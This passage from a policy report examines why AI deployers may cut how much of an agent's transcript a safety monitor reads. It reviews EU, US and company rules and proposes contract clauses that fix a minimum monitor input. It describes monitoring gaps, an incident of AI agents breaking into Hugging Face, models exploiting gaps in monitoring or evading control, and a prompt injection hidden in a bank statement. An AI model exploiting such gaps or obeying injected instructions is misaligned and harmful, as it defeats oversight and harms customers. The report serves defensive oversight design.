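The trial is strong evidence that who chooses, pays and checks an auditor affects the result. It is weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. A contract for AI monitoring that copied only the pooled payment might achieve much less.

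### How far the comparison holds

Enforcement orders cover only banks whose monitoring failed. A bank that kept its budget flat and still monitored well would not appear in them, so these cases can't show how often cost pressure leads to gaps. TD Bank may well be unusual, since FinCEN found that it spent roughly a tenth as much on anti-money-laundering controls as its peers, which were under the same laws and also had an incentive to save. The Gujarat trial doesn't have this problem because the researchers did not select plants for known failures in their audits.

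The size of a monitoring gap is weak evidence of its cause, as with Anthropic's contractor traffic. Emails and budget records linked TD Bank's failure to close its gap to cost, while JPMorgan's even larger gap on one exchange was a mistake.

In these cases, the organisation that paid for monitoring also decided its scope, and what it left out produced no alerts that might have made anyone suspicious. The same is true of an AI deployer that shortens its monitor's input, whatever its motive.

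The costs of expanding monitoring are less similar. TD Bank needed years to replace its software, but an AI deployer can often give a monitor more text by changing a setting, and the price of processing text is falling quickly. A deployer can therefore close a gap in its monitoring much sooner than the bank could, unless it lacks people to review the extra flags.

The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on the auditor's motives. An AI monitor earns no fee, so it has no financial reason to hide what it finds, although a company that sells monitoring may protect its fees by offering customers settings that raise few alarms. Second checks also work differently, because engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading by measuring the same chimney again, while an AI monitor that rereads the same shortened input will probably give the same wrong answer.

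US law required TD Bank to monitor for money laundering, examiners inspected it regularly, and prosecutors could charge it with crimes, yet the gap in its monitoring lasted more than a decade. An AI deployer with no such duty has less reason to fear legal penalties if its monitor reads too little, but it often bears more of the resulting damage itself than a bank does when it misses money laundering.

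## What laws and safety frameworks require monitors to read

TD Bank was legally required to monitor its customers' transactions. Companies that build or run AI agents increasingly have duties of their own, such as keeping records, arranging human oversight and publishing how they manage risk. But the main AI laws and company frameworks set no minimum for how much of a transcript an automated monitor must read. OpenAI came closest to setting one in August 2026, when it made a rule for itself that simple classifiers check every token that certain models generate. No outsider can enforce that rule, and OpenAI changed the system within weeks.

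The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets credit. A separate EU code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The other texts in the table are voluntary, including the developers' own frameworks and the White House accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

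| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires | Minimum monitor input | Changes and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logging, human oversight and monitoring | None | Substantial modifications need a new assessment; national authorities check |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Risk assessment, safety measures, monitoring after release | None | Framework updates go to the EU's AI Office, which checks |
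| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework, which the developer must follow | None, unless the developer's framework sets one | Developers publish framework changes within 30 days; the attorney general enforces |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | None, unless the developer's framework sets one | A new state office oversees developers |
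| OpenAI's August 2026 rule | OpenAI | Monitoring of tool use by its most capable models | Every token the model generates, in the first stage only | OpenAI can change it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Safeguards that match a model's capabilities | None | Internal advisers and a board committee |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | Nobody yet | Live monitoring and tamper-proof transcripts during training | Asks for high recall instead | Not yet settled |
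| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Safety roadmaps and Risk Reports | None | Outside reviewers examine some reports |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Safeguards that match a model's capabilities | None | Internal governance |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None announced | The auditor checks; no court can enforce it |

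### OpenAI's rule for every token

OpenAI announced its rule on 18 August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had until then concentrated on its internal agents and frontier training runs and had not monitored all tool use.

The first stage of the new system uses activation classifiers, which work like the probes described earlier. They run "at every sampled token", meaning every token the model generates. Automated investigators then examine whatever the classifiers flag, including the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After concluding on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber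 capabilities, OpenAI extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use.

The rule requires all of this traffic to be monitored, and the first stage covers everything the model writes. Tool results affect the classifiers' scores only indirectly, through the model's activations. The rule sets no minimum for the later stages, so investigators don't have to read sessions that the classifiers score as harmless.

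OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a company that spent $10 million on computation would spend another $2 million on monitoring it. Saving that money would give the company a reason to relax a monitoring rule once memories of the incident that prompted it had faded.

NDTV Profit reported that by 29 October OpenAI had let frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers. The check on every token no longer applied to some of the traffic for which OpenAI had required it ten weeks earlier. This may well have improved detection, since a language model can interpret text that a simple classifier can't. But OpenAI didn't need outside permission for the change, and wouldn't have needed it even if the change had weakened detection.

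OpenAI described its coverage more generally in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This statement would still be true if OpenAI halved what its reviewing model reads.

### Keeping logs and reading them

A duty to keep a log, which is a stored record of events, doesn't oblige anybody to read it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months and, in a separate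 paragraph, to monitor how the system operates (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Keeping a log costs far less than reading it. A session of 400,000 tokens takes about 1.6 megabytes as plain text. At an illustrative storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for six months costs about a fiftieth of a cent. A monitor that reads the session once, at $1 per million tokens, costs 40 cents, or about 2,000 times as much. A deployer can therefore cheaply meet the duty to keep logs and still save nearly all of the combined cost by cutting what its monitor reads.

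Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging every step of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive. But they include the cost of processing the logs, and they probably have in mind something larger than plain text files. Screenshots and searchable databases would cost more than plain text.

Logs are still useful because somebody can read them later, but six months may be too short a time to keep them. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers missed contractor conversations for eleven months, and Anthropic could search those conversations afterwards because it had kept them. A deployer with the same gap that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first five months of evidence by the time it noticed.

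The Act also does not specify what most logs must contain. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider would probably have trouble defending an agent's log that omits tool results, because prompt injections often arrive in them.

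Article 12 does set minimum log contents for one class of system, remote biometric identification, which can recognise people by comparing their faces with a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Lawmakers could write a similar list for AI monitors, but they should fix one gap. The list covers only input that produced a match, so an inspector couldn't use the compulsory log to find people the system failed to recognise. A log of only flagged sessions would be equally useless for finding harm that a monitor missed.

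Some deployers may struggle even to keep logs properly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems. As proof of human oversight, IAPP asks for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and it does not accept an organisation chart. A deployer could provide all three even if its monitor read only a tenth of each session.

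### Severe cuts and general duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to monitor their operation and detect anomalies. Nobody can read everything a busy agent does, so human overseers will often depend on an automated monitor. A regulator could then ask whether the overseers can still detect anomalies when the monitor reads very little.

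General duties are more useful against severe cuts to what a monitor reads than against moderate ones. Suppose a regulator plants 100 harmful actions, spread evenly through a deployer's sessions, and the monitor catches 90% of those it reads. If it reads only the last 5% of each session, it catches four or five of the 100, which few people would call effective oversight. If it reads 70% of each session, it catches 63, and the regulator has a much weaker case. The Act sets no figure for recall, and the deployer could argue that human reviewers and limits on the agent's access make up the difference.

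Article 26 protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. It probably doesn't allow the deployer to drop those measures to save money.

The provider's instructions for use could set a more precise minimum, because deployers must follow them and base their monitoring on them. If the instructions required a monitor to receive all tool calls and results, a deployer that removed the results would break the rule, and nobody would have to decide what "effective" means. The provider might want to write such an instruction because it wants customers to discover faults early, but a long monitor input makes its product more expensive to run than a competitor's.

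This approach may not work for banks. Under Article 26, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The bank that Srikumar and Nguyen imagine might therefore answer mainly to its financial regulator.

A large cut to what a monitor reads might also count as a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for when it first assessed the system against the Act's requirements, and that affects whether the system still meets them. Suppose a provider assessed an agent together with a monitor that read whole transcripts, and a deployer later limited the monitor to a tenth of each one. The deployer could then become the provider under Article 25 and take on duties that would cost it far more than it had saved on tokens.

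A deployer can avoid this risk by adding its own monitor, which the provider's assessment never covered, or by choosing a system whose provider planned for adjustable input limits from the start.

Part of Article 26 may even encourage deployers to read less. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must also suspend use of the system. The deployer avoids these expenses when its monitor misses an incident. In the loss-sharing model, they reduce the deployer's benefit from reading more, because they offset some of the savings from each harm that the monitor catches. A deployer with inadequate monitoring would still be breaking the law, but an authority would have to discover this.

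Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, in proportion to the risk. Some of this data may come from deployers. A deployer whose monitor reads little will have less to pass on, so the provider may miss a fault that also affects other customers.

The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group, so even after these dates the duties would not normally apply to the internal coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor.

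Lawmakers have good reasons not to set how much text a monitor must read. A law requiring monitors to read the entire transcript would prohibit Anthropic's auto mode classifier, even though Anthropic shortened the classifier's input partly to improve detection. A fixed number of tokens would also become outdated quickly. For example, a minimum based on Model Armor's first length limit would now be very low.

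### Laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, but the developer decides what monitoring to promise. If a developer broke a promise that monitors would read whole transcripts, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, so a vague promise carries much less risk.

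OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as tools for monitoring a model after launch, but doesn't specify how much any of them must read. The framework also sorts models into three tiers by their ability to escape human control. A model in the second tier can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. In the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model has evaded control. These tiers describe what the model can do, so they wouldn't change if OpenAI shortened the monitor's input.

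OpenAI has committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If the reasoning depends on a monitor, a large cut to what the monitor reads should be one of those conditions. OpenAI would then have to reconsider whether the risks were still acceptable if it made such a cut.

SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and to justify them. If a framework specifies only "automated detection", the developer can shorten the monitor's input without changing the framework, so it has no change to publish. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. This ban would probably apply to a developer that claimed to read full transcripts while truncating them. It would be harder to apply if the developer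 truncated transcripts but truthfully claimed only to monitor every session.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure, and requires signatories to monitor their models after release. The AI Office receives the signatories' frameworks and reports, so it could ask what their monitors read, even though the code doesn't specify how much they must read.

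Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a monitor reads less than the developer promised, but if the developer promised nothing specific, the auditor has no figure to compare the monitor's input with.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 also deal with outside checks. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct. SB 813 proposed having state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and its early version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Because this protection would reduce a developer's share of the loss, the loss-sharing model predicts that the developer's monitors would read less, unless certification depended on what they read.

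The US standards agency NIST published work on monitoring deployed AI in 2026, but its guidance is voluntary, so a figure from NIST would bind a deployer only if a law or contract referred to it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also has no legal force, but it goes further on which types of content to monitor. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, it calls for monitoring agents' written reasoning as well as their inputs and outputs.

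Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' records, which would show which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. A rule setting the minimum that a monitor must receive could then specify types of record instead of a number of tokens.

### Company frameworks and the White House accord

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives an example of a possible safeguard in which all of an agent's actions go into a database that nobody can edit, and monitoring routines later review them for evidence of harm. Taken literally, this would have a monitor read every action, though not necessarily the tool results. OpenAI doesn't commit to using this safeguard.

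The framework has firmer rules about changes. For models that reach its High capability level, OpenAI staff must follow a formal process to document, test and approve all modifications to systems and infrastructure. If this covers monitors, an engineer who shortened an input to save money would have to leave a record, though it would stay inside the company unless OpenAI chose to share it.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or somebody he appoints, provides the resources for safeguards and also decides which remaining risks to accept. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block a decision, although the board can reverse one. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, this arrangement is risky because the person who benefits from a smaller monitoring bill also judges whether the monitoring is good enough. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework.

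Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and now relies heavily on published Risk Reports. The sampling rates described earlier come from one of them. Few companies publish this much detail, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to maintain those rates. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework suggested in 2025 that an automated monitor could check a model's written reasoning, but didn't specify how much of it.

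In September, OpenAI proposed stricter rules for the whole industry in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework to put it into practice.

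OpenAI's proposal treats records and monitoring as separate safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends write-once storage for transcripts, so that nobody can alter them, and live monitoring with high recall. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read this reasoning. A rule on the minimum that monitors must read would therefore have to distinguish monitors from graders.

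Requiring high recall has some advantages over requiring a minimum input. It would also apply if a developer kept the full input but switched to a weaker monitor, and it would allow cuts that don't harm detection. However, a monitor that scores well on short test transcripts can still have low recall on real sessions. OpenAI's proposal also covers only training, so it wouldn't help customers who run agents in their own businesses.

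The White House accord commits its signatories to having an external auditor. It is voluntary but may still have some effect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and described this as meeting its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can get access to OpenAI's monitoring systems, so they may be able to see what a monitor reads. Apollo will examine whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. In the post, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't give assessors the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

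### Data minimisation as a limit

Data protection law can give a deployer a legitimate reason to shorten a monitor's input. Under the data minimisation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may use only personal data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. An agent that handles emails or medical records produces transcripts full of personal data, so the deployer has to justify letting a monitor read them. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 26 of the EU AI Act.

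A deployer that mainly wants to save money could also cite data minimisation, but the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose. If a monitor meant to catch leaks reads too little to catch them, the deployer is using personal data without achieving much. The GDPR therefore gives little support to cutting a monitor's input so far that the monitor becomes nearly useless.

Privacy measures can also remove the evidence a monitor needs. In the leak Xu studied, an assistant gave a customer somebody else's address. If software blacked out every address before the monitor read the transcript, the monitor couldn't detect the mistake. The deployer could instead replace each address with a consistent label, such as "address A" or "address B". If the monitor also had a record of which label belonged to which customer, it could detect the mistake without seeing the addresses themselves.

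Deployers can protect privacy without shortening the monitor's input. They can delete transcripts sooner or let fewer employees see them, which saves little on reading, or replace names and addresses with labels, which costs extra. Truncation saves money, but it removes text by position rather than sensitivity. A deployer that drops the first half of each transcript on privacy grounds should be able to explain why that half is more sensitive than the second.

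Some deployers will have to explain in writing what their monitor reads and why. The GDPR requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information in preparing it. The assessment would be a natural place for the explanation. But companies generally don't have to publish these assessments, so customers may never see the explanation unless they ask for it.

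## Contract terms that would fix a minimum monitor input

Two companies can agree by contract on how much a monitor must read, even if no law requires it. AI providers' contracts already include detailed terms on monitoring, but these mostly cover how long the provider keeps a customer's data and who may look at it. No public contract appears to state what share of a transcript a monitor must read.

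### What providers' terms let a monitor read

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of its customers' traffic for up to 30 days to look for misuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which both keep almost all of the customers' content out of these logs. In return, these customers become "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies". This makes the deployer's own monitor more important, but the terms set no minimum for what it reads.

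Under ZDR, a provider's classifiers can still read each request as it arrives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says its existing systems for ZDR customers evaluate "each interaction individually". An agent's request usually repeats the session so far, so such a check may cover a single session well, but it can't connect requests from different sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

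Some customers accept less monitoring for reasons other than cost or privacy. For example, a company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada, Japan or India must first get approval for one of the two arrangements that keep content out of the logs.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its API returns an error if an organisation without retention tries to use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*).

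Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns across requests without showing the text to their staff. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer holds the data or the encryption keys, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Anthropic's software analyses the data, which the customer can keep in its own cloud account, and sends any flags to the customer.

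Cloud companies add their own terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for later automated checks of all traffic on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but on most OpenAI models AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier flagged. A deployer could therefore sharply reduce what the later check receives by switching models. Microsoft checks prompts and responses in real time and lets some customers apply for modified abuse monitoring.

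The table gives the wording in four of these arrangements that comes closest to a rule on how much a monitor reads.

| Provider | Operative words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private retention | OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review | The size of the sample |
| Anthropic, customer-held data | Anthropic analyses "a rolling window of traffic" | The length of the window and the share read |
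| AWS, Bedrock terms of April 2026 | AWS "may run these classifiers" | Whether AWS runs them at all |
| Microsoft, modified monitoring | Without human review, detection "may be less accurate", according to Microsoft | How much less accurate |

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recommends asking providers where they store customer data, how long they keep it and what they do with it. A customer that relies on a provider's monitoring should also ask how much of the data the monitor reads.

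### Insurers and outside evaluators

An insurer that pays for harm has a financial interest in what the monitor reads. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from a company that also arranges insurance, calls for logs of agents' activity and regular outside testing. The standard doesn't appear to set a minimum amount that a monitor must read, and an agent can pass an outside test even if nobody reads its logs.

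Insurance that doesn't require a minimum monitor input could strengthen the incentive to shorten what monitors read, because the deployer would bear less of any loss. An insurer could offset this with a discount. If having the monitor read everything reduced expected claims from $200,000 to $120,000 a year, the insurer could take up to $80,000 off the annual premium of a deployer that proved its monitor did so.

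Outside assessors could verify that proof. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors can include access to its monitoring systems, but assessors also need an agreed minimum to compare against the monitor's input.

### Content and counting

A clause on minimum input should bind whoever operates the monitor. In Anthropic's new system, the customer stores the data, but Anthropic runs the detection and doesn't charge for it. Anthropic therefore presumably saves money on computing if the monitor reads less, and a clause that bound only the customer wouldn't stop Anthropic from shortening the input. In the sample terms below, "the Operator" is the party that runs the monitor and sets its input. The numbers are illustrative.

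> 1. The Operator must give the Monitor all standing instructions, user messages, tool calls and tool results from each monitored session. It must also give the Monitor the agent's written reasoning, in a separate reading.

The contract requires a separate reading because evidence conflicts on whether monitors do better with the agent's reasoning. METR found that monitors caught far more when they had it, while Anthropic's monitor on the Mythos 5 incident flagged far more without it. Two readings cost nearly twice as much as one, but neither party has to guess which kind of harm the agent will do. If tests show that one reading adds nothing, the parties can drop it under the contract's rules for changes.

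> 2. Input coverage is the share of recorded tokens that the Monitor received, calculated separately for each type of content. A token counts once, however often the Monitor rereads it.

A deployer could easily meet a contract that sets only a minimum percentage by giving the monitor the wrong text. If a session contains 5,000 tokens of tool calls and 95,000 tokens of tool results, a monitor that reads only the results covers 95% of the tokens but none of the agent's actions. If the percentage counts steps instead, a monitor could skip one long document and miss half the text of a 100-step session while still covering 99% of the steps. If it counts sessions, the deployer could truncate each one by any amount.

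The rule about rereading stops deployers from meeting the minimum by having the monitor read the same text repeatedly. A monitor that reads the first 10,000 tokens of a 100,000-token session ten times has processed 100,000 tokens but covered only 10% of the session.

As in the completeness check described earlier, the number of recorded tokens must come from the platform that runs the agent.

### A minimum for each risk level

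> 3. The Operator must meet the minimum for the agent's risk level, which depends on the tools the agent can use.

| Risk level | What the agent can do | Sessions monitored | Minimum for each type of content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read public information | 5%, chosen at random | 95% | One week |
| Medium | Read confidential records | All | 95% | One day |
| High | Move money, open accounts or send confidential data out | All | 100% | Before each such action; the rest within a day |

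The 5% allowance at the lower levels is for technical failures, and the operator is not allowed to choose what falls into it. Basing the levels on tools leaves less room for argument than asking the deployer to rate each session's risk, since a deployer that wants to save money has a reason to call a session low-risk. Tool-based levels also give the deployer a reason to remove tools its agent doesn't need.

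Reading long transcripts in full could lower a monitor's recall, as Martin and Roger's experiments suggest. The clause therefore lets the operator split a session into pieces, as long as the monitor receives every token at least once. If each piece is 50,000 tokens long and repeats the last 5,000 of the one before, the monitor reads about 11% more text than the session contains. The operator should also run a check on excerpts from the whole session to find harm spread over distant pieces.

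Fixed minimums also go out of date, so the parties should review them at least once a year. Percentages stay useful longer than token limits because the required amount grows with the session, and a list of tools stays useful longer than a list of models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company added models to its list in June, August and November 2026, so a contract that named each model would have needed two amendments in five months. AWS's rules have changed quickly too. In June, Bedrock customers could use Claude Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now labels that data-sharing mode "legacy".

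### Summaries and changes

> 4. A summary does not count towards the minimum. The Operator may use summaries in addition, and the Deployer must keep the original for 90 days.

Without this rule, an operator could replace a transcript with a one-page summary and report that the monitor had read all of it. The model that writes the summary does read the original, so the parties could count that reading toward the minimum if the model can also flag problems.

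The retention period has to be long enough for the checks that depend on it. If the deployer deletes transcripts after 30 days, a reviewer who arrives at the end of a 90-day quarter can examine only the last third of the quarter. The Stack reports that customers who hold their own data can store it under their own retention policies, which may give them some control over this period. A customer that kept data for a week instead of a month would limit how far back the provider's monitor could look, though Anthropic's 30-day requirement may rule that out.

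> 5. The Operator must give 30 days' notice before it reduces the Monitor's input or changes its model, instructions or threshold. It must first test the old and new versions on the same planted cases.

Providers already promise notice of some changes. OpenAI tells affected customers in writing before it makes a model ineligible for ZDR. By contrast, Anthropic "may modify or withdraw" its temporary ZDR option for Covered Models. OpenAI's notice protects customers from a provider that wants to keep more of their data, and clause 5 would give similar protection against a monitor that reads less.

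An operator that discovers a new attack can't wait 30 days to change the monitor. It should be able to make the change at once if it tells the other parties within three days and completes the test within two weeks. An emergency change that reduces the input should expire after those two weeks unless the test supports it.

### A signed record of what the monitor received

> 6. For each run, the Operator must sign a record that identifies the session and lists the messages the Monitor received, the number of tokens of each type, the Monitor's version and the result.

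The record should also contain a hash of the input, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash. An investigator can extract the listed messages from the original transcript, recalculate the hash and confirm exactly what the monitor received. Each record should include the hash of the previous record, so that nobody can remove one from the middle of the series unnoticed.

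A million such records, at 500 bytes each, take up half a gigabyte, which costs about a cent a month to store at the price used earlier.

Anthropic already logs every time a member of its staff views retained content from Covered Models, in a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify. It also offers customers their own encryption keys, and the customer's cloud provider records every operation that Anthropic performs with those keys. The provider's record can show that Anthropic unlocked data, but not how much of it a model then read, because one use of a key might unlock a single message or many.

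A signature proves who made a record, but the signer could still lie. It is therefore best for the deployer's platform to count what the agent produced and for a separate company to sign a record of what the monitor received. Both would then have to falsify their figures to hide a gap. Even an accurate record can't show that the monitor understood the text.

Companies may worry that these records reveal trade secrets. The records contain counts and hashes instead of transcripts, though anyone can work out a short text such as "approve" from its hash by trying likely words. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing it prevents this. The monitor's instructions can also stay confidential, because an attacker could learn from them what to avoid. An outside reviewer can inspect them on the operator's premises.

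### Rereading, payment and breach

> 7. Each week, an independent reviewer chooses 2% of completed high-risk sessions at random. A different model must read them in full.

The reviewer chooses which sessions to review after they have ended, so neither the operator nor the agent can treat those sessions differently. A reviewer using a different model may find harm that the first model misses even with the full text.

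> 8. The Operator pays for the minimum. A party that wants the Monitor to read more pays for the addition.

The operator can pass its costs on in its prices, but the contract should state the monitoring charge separately so that the operator can't later cut monitoring and quietly keep the savings. Storage is a minor cost. In Anthropic's system, customers who hold their own data pay their cloud provider to store it, read it and move it out. Moving 1.2 billion tokens of plain text, about 4.8 gigabytes, costs 43 cents at an illustrative 9 cents per gigabyte, while having a model read the same text costs $1,200 at $1 per million tokens.

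> 9. If the input falls below the minimum, the Operator must tell the other parties within three days and reread the affected sessions at its own expense. If it fails to report a gap it knew about, it also pays a penalty.

Rereading the text the monitor skipped removes the saving from skipping it and may still reveal any harm. Gaps that the operator reports itself should cost it less, because a penalty for every gap would give it a reason not to look for them. For high-risk agents, the deployer should also suspend the affected tools until the monitor works again.

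### A bank's agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to open accounts. The agent verifies applicants' identities, pulls their credit histories and, at the end of each session, opens the account or refuses. The model's developer runs the monitor on transcripts that stay in the bank's cloud account. Some large American banks have asked for something close to this. Anthropic quotes a Wells Fargo representative describing the arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

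The bank, the developer and the bank's regulator want different things from the monitor, but the same minimum input can serve all three if each receives only the results it needs.

| Principal | What it wants to find | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Leaks, fraud and decisions it can't defend | Full alerts, and the transcripts it already holds |
| Developer | Misuse of its model | The category and severity of each alert |
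| Regulator | Evidence that the monitoring works | Monthly coverage by type of content, test results, and the right to choose sessions for rereading |

A regulator usually won't sign this contract, so the bank and the developer would have to expressly grant the regulator these rights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff", so the bank also has to provide people to read the alerts.

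The bank has 20,000 sessions a month. An average session has 60,000 tokens: 3,000 of instructions and messages, 2,000 of tool calls, 45,000 of tool results and 10,000 of written reasoning. Before the agent opens the account, the monitor reads everything except the reasoning, which is 50,000 tokens. Afterwards, it reads all 60,000. At $1 per million tokens, the two readings cost $2,200 a month. Rereading 2% of sessions with a model that costs five times as much per token adds $120.

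Now suppose the developer saves $1,440 a month by limiting the monitor to the first 9,000 tokens of tool results in each session. An applicant then hides an instruction on a late page of an uploaded bank statement, telling the agent to treat his identity as verified. The monitor's input shows the agent opening the account but omits the instruction that caused it.

The signed records show the change on the first day, when coverage of tool results falls from 100% to 20%. If the gap lasts a month, the developer has to repeat both readings for $2,200, which is more than it saved. But if the other parties had only a 50% chance of discovering the gap, the expected cost would be $1,100 and the cut would still save money. A reliable record therefore reduces the need for a large penalty.

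The saving from one bank is too small to tempt a large company, but a developer that made the same cut for 1,000 similar customers would save $1.44 million a month. The incentive could therefore be much stronger for the developer than for any one bank.

Under the clause, the developer receives only categories and severities, so it can't compare transcripts from different banks. It could miss an applicant who spreads a fraud over five banks and may look harmless at each. Keeping the banks' data private takes priority over finding such patterns, unless the banks agree to share more.

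Privacy is also a concern for the applicants, who haven't signed the contract but whose identity documents the monitor reads. The bank can replace their names and account numbers with consistent labels and limit human review to flagged sessions, while still giving the monitor the rest of the text.

A small deployer could afford to have the monitor read its sessions but perhaps not to meet the clause's other requirements. A credit union with 200 such sessions a month would pay about $22 for the monitor to read them, while writing planted cases, checking records and hiring a reviewer could easily cost thousands of dollars. The developer could spread these costs by offering a standard package, with one set of tests for all customers that use the same monitor settings.

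### Three designs compared

A fixed minimum input is one way to protect the principals from a deployer that shortens what the monitor reads to save money. They could instead require the monitor to catch a certain share of planted cases, or have someone other than the deployer fund and run it.

| | Fixed input minimum | Required detection rate | Separately funded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider checks | Token counts in signed records | Results on planted cases | Who pays, who decides, and what data the monitor receives |
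| Can a shorter input comply? | No | Yes, if detection holds up | The outside operator decides |
| Can a weak monitor comply? | Yes | No, for the harms in the test | Yes, if the outside operator chooses one |

A fixed minimum input works best when nobody knows what the harm will look like, because no model can use evidence it never receives. It is also easy to verify. Its main weakness is that an operator can meet the requirement by giving all the tokens to a cheap model that makes little use of them. The contract could name an approved model, but that model would soon be out of date.

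A required detection rate addresses this directly. It suits familiar harms, such as leaks of client records, for which testers can write realistic cases. Its main weakness is that the operator may prepare for the test and neglect everything else. If the planted cases always involve credit histories, the operator could stop giving the monitor emails to read without affecting the score.

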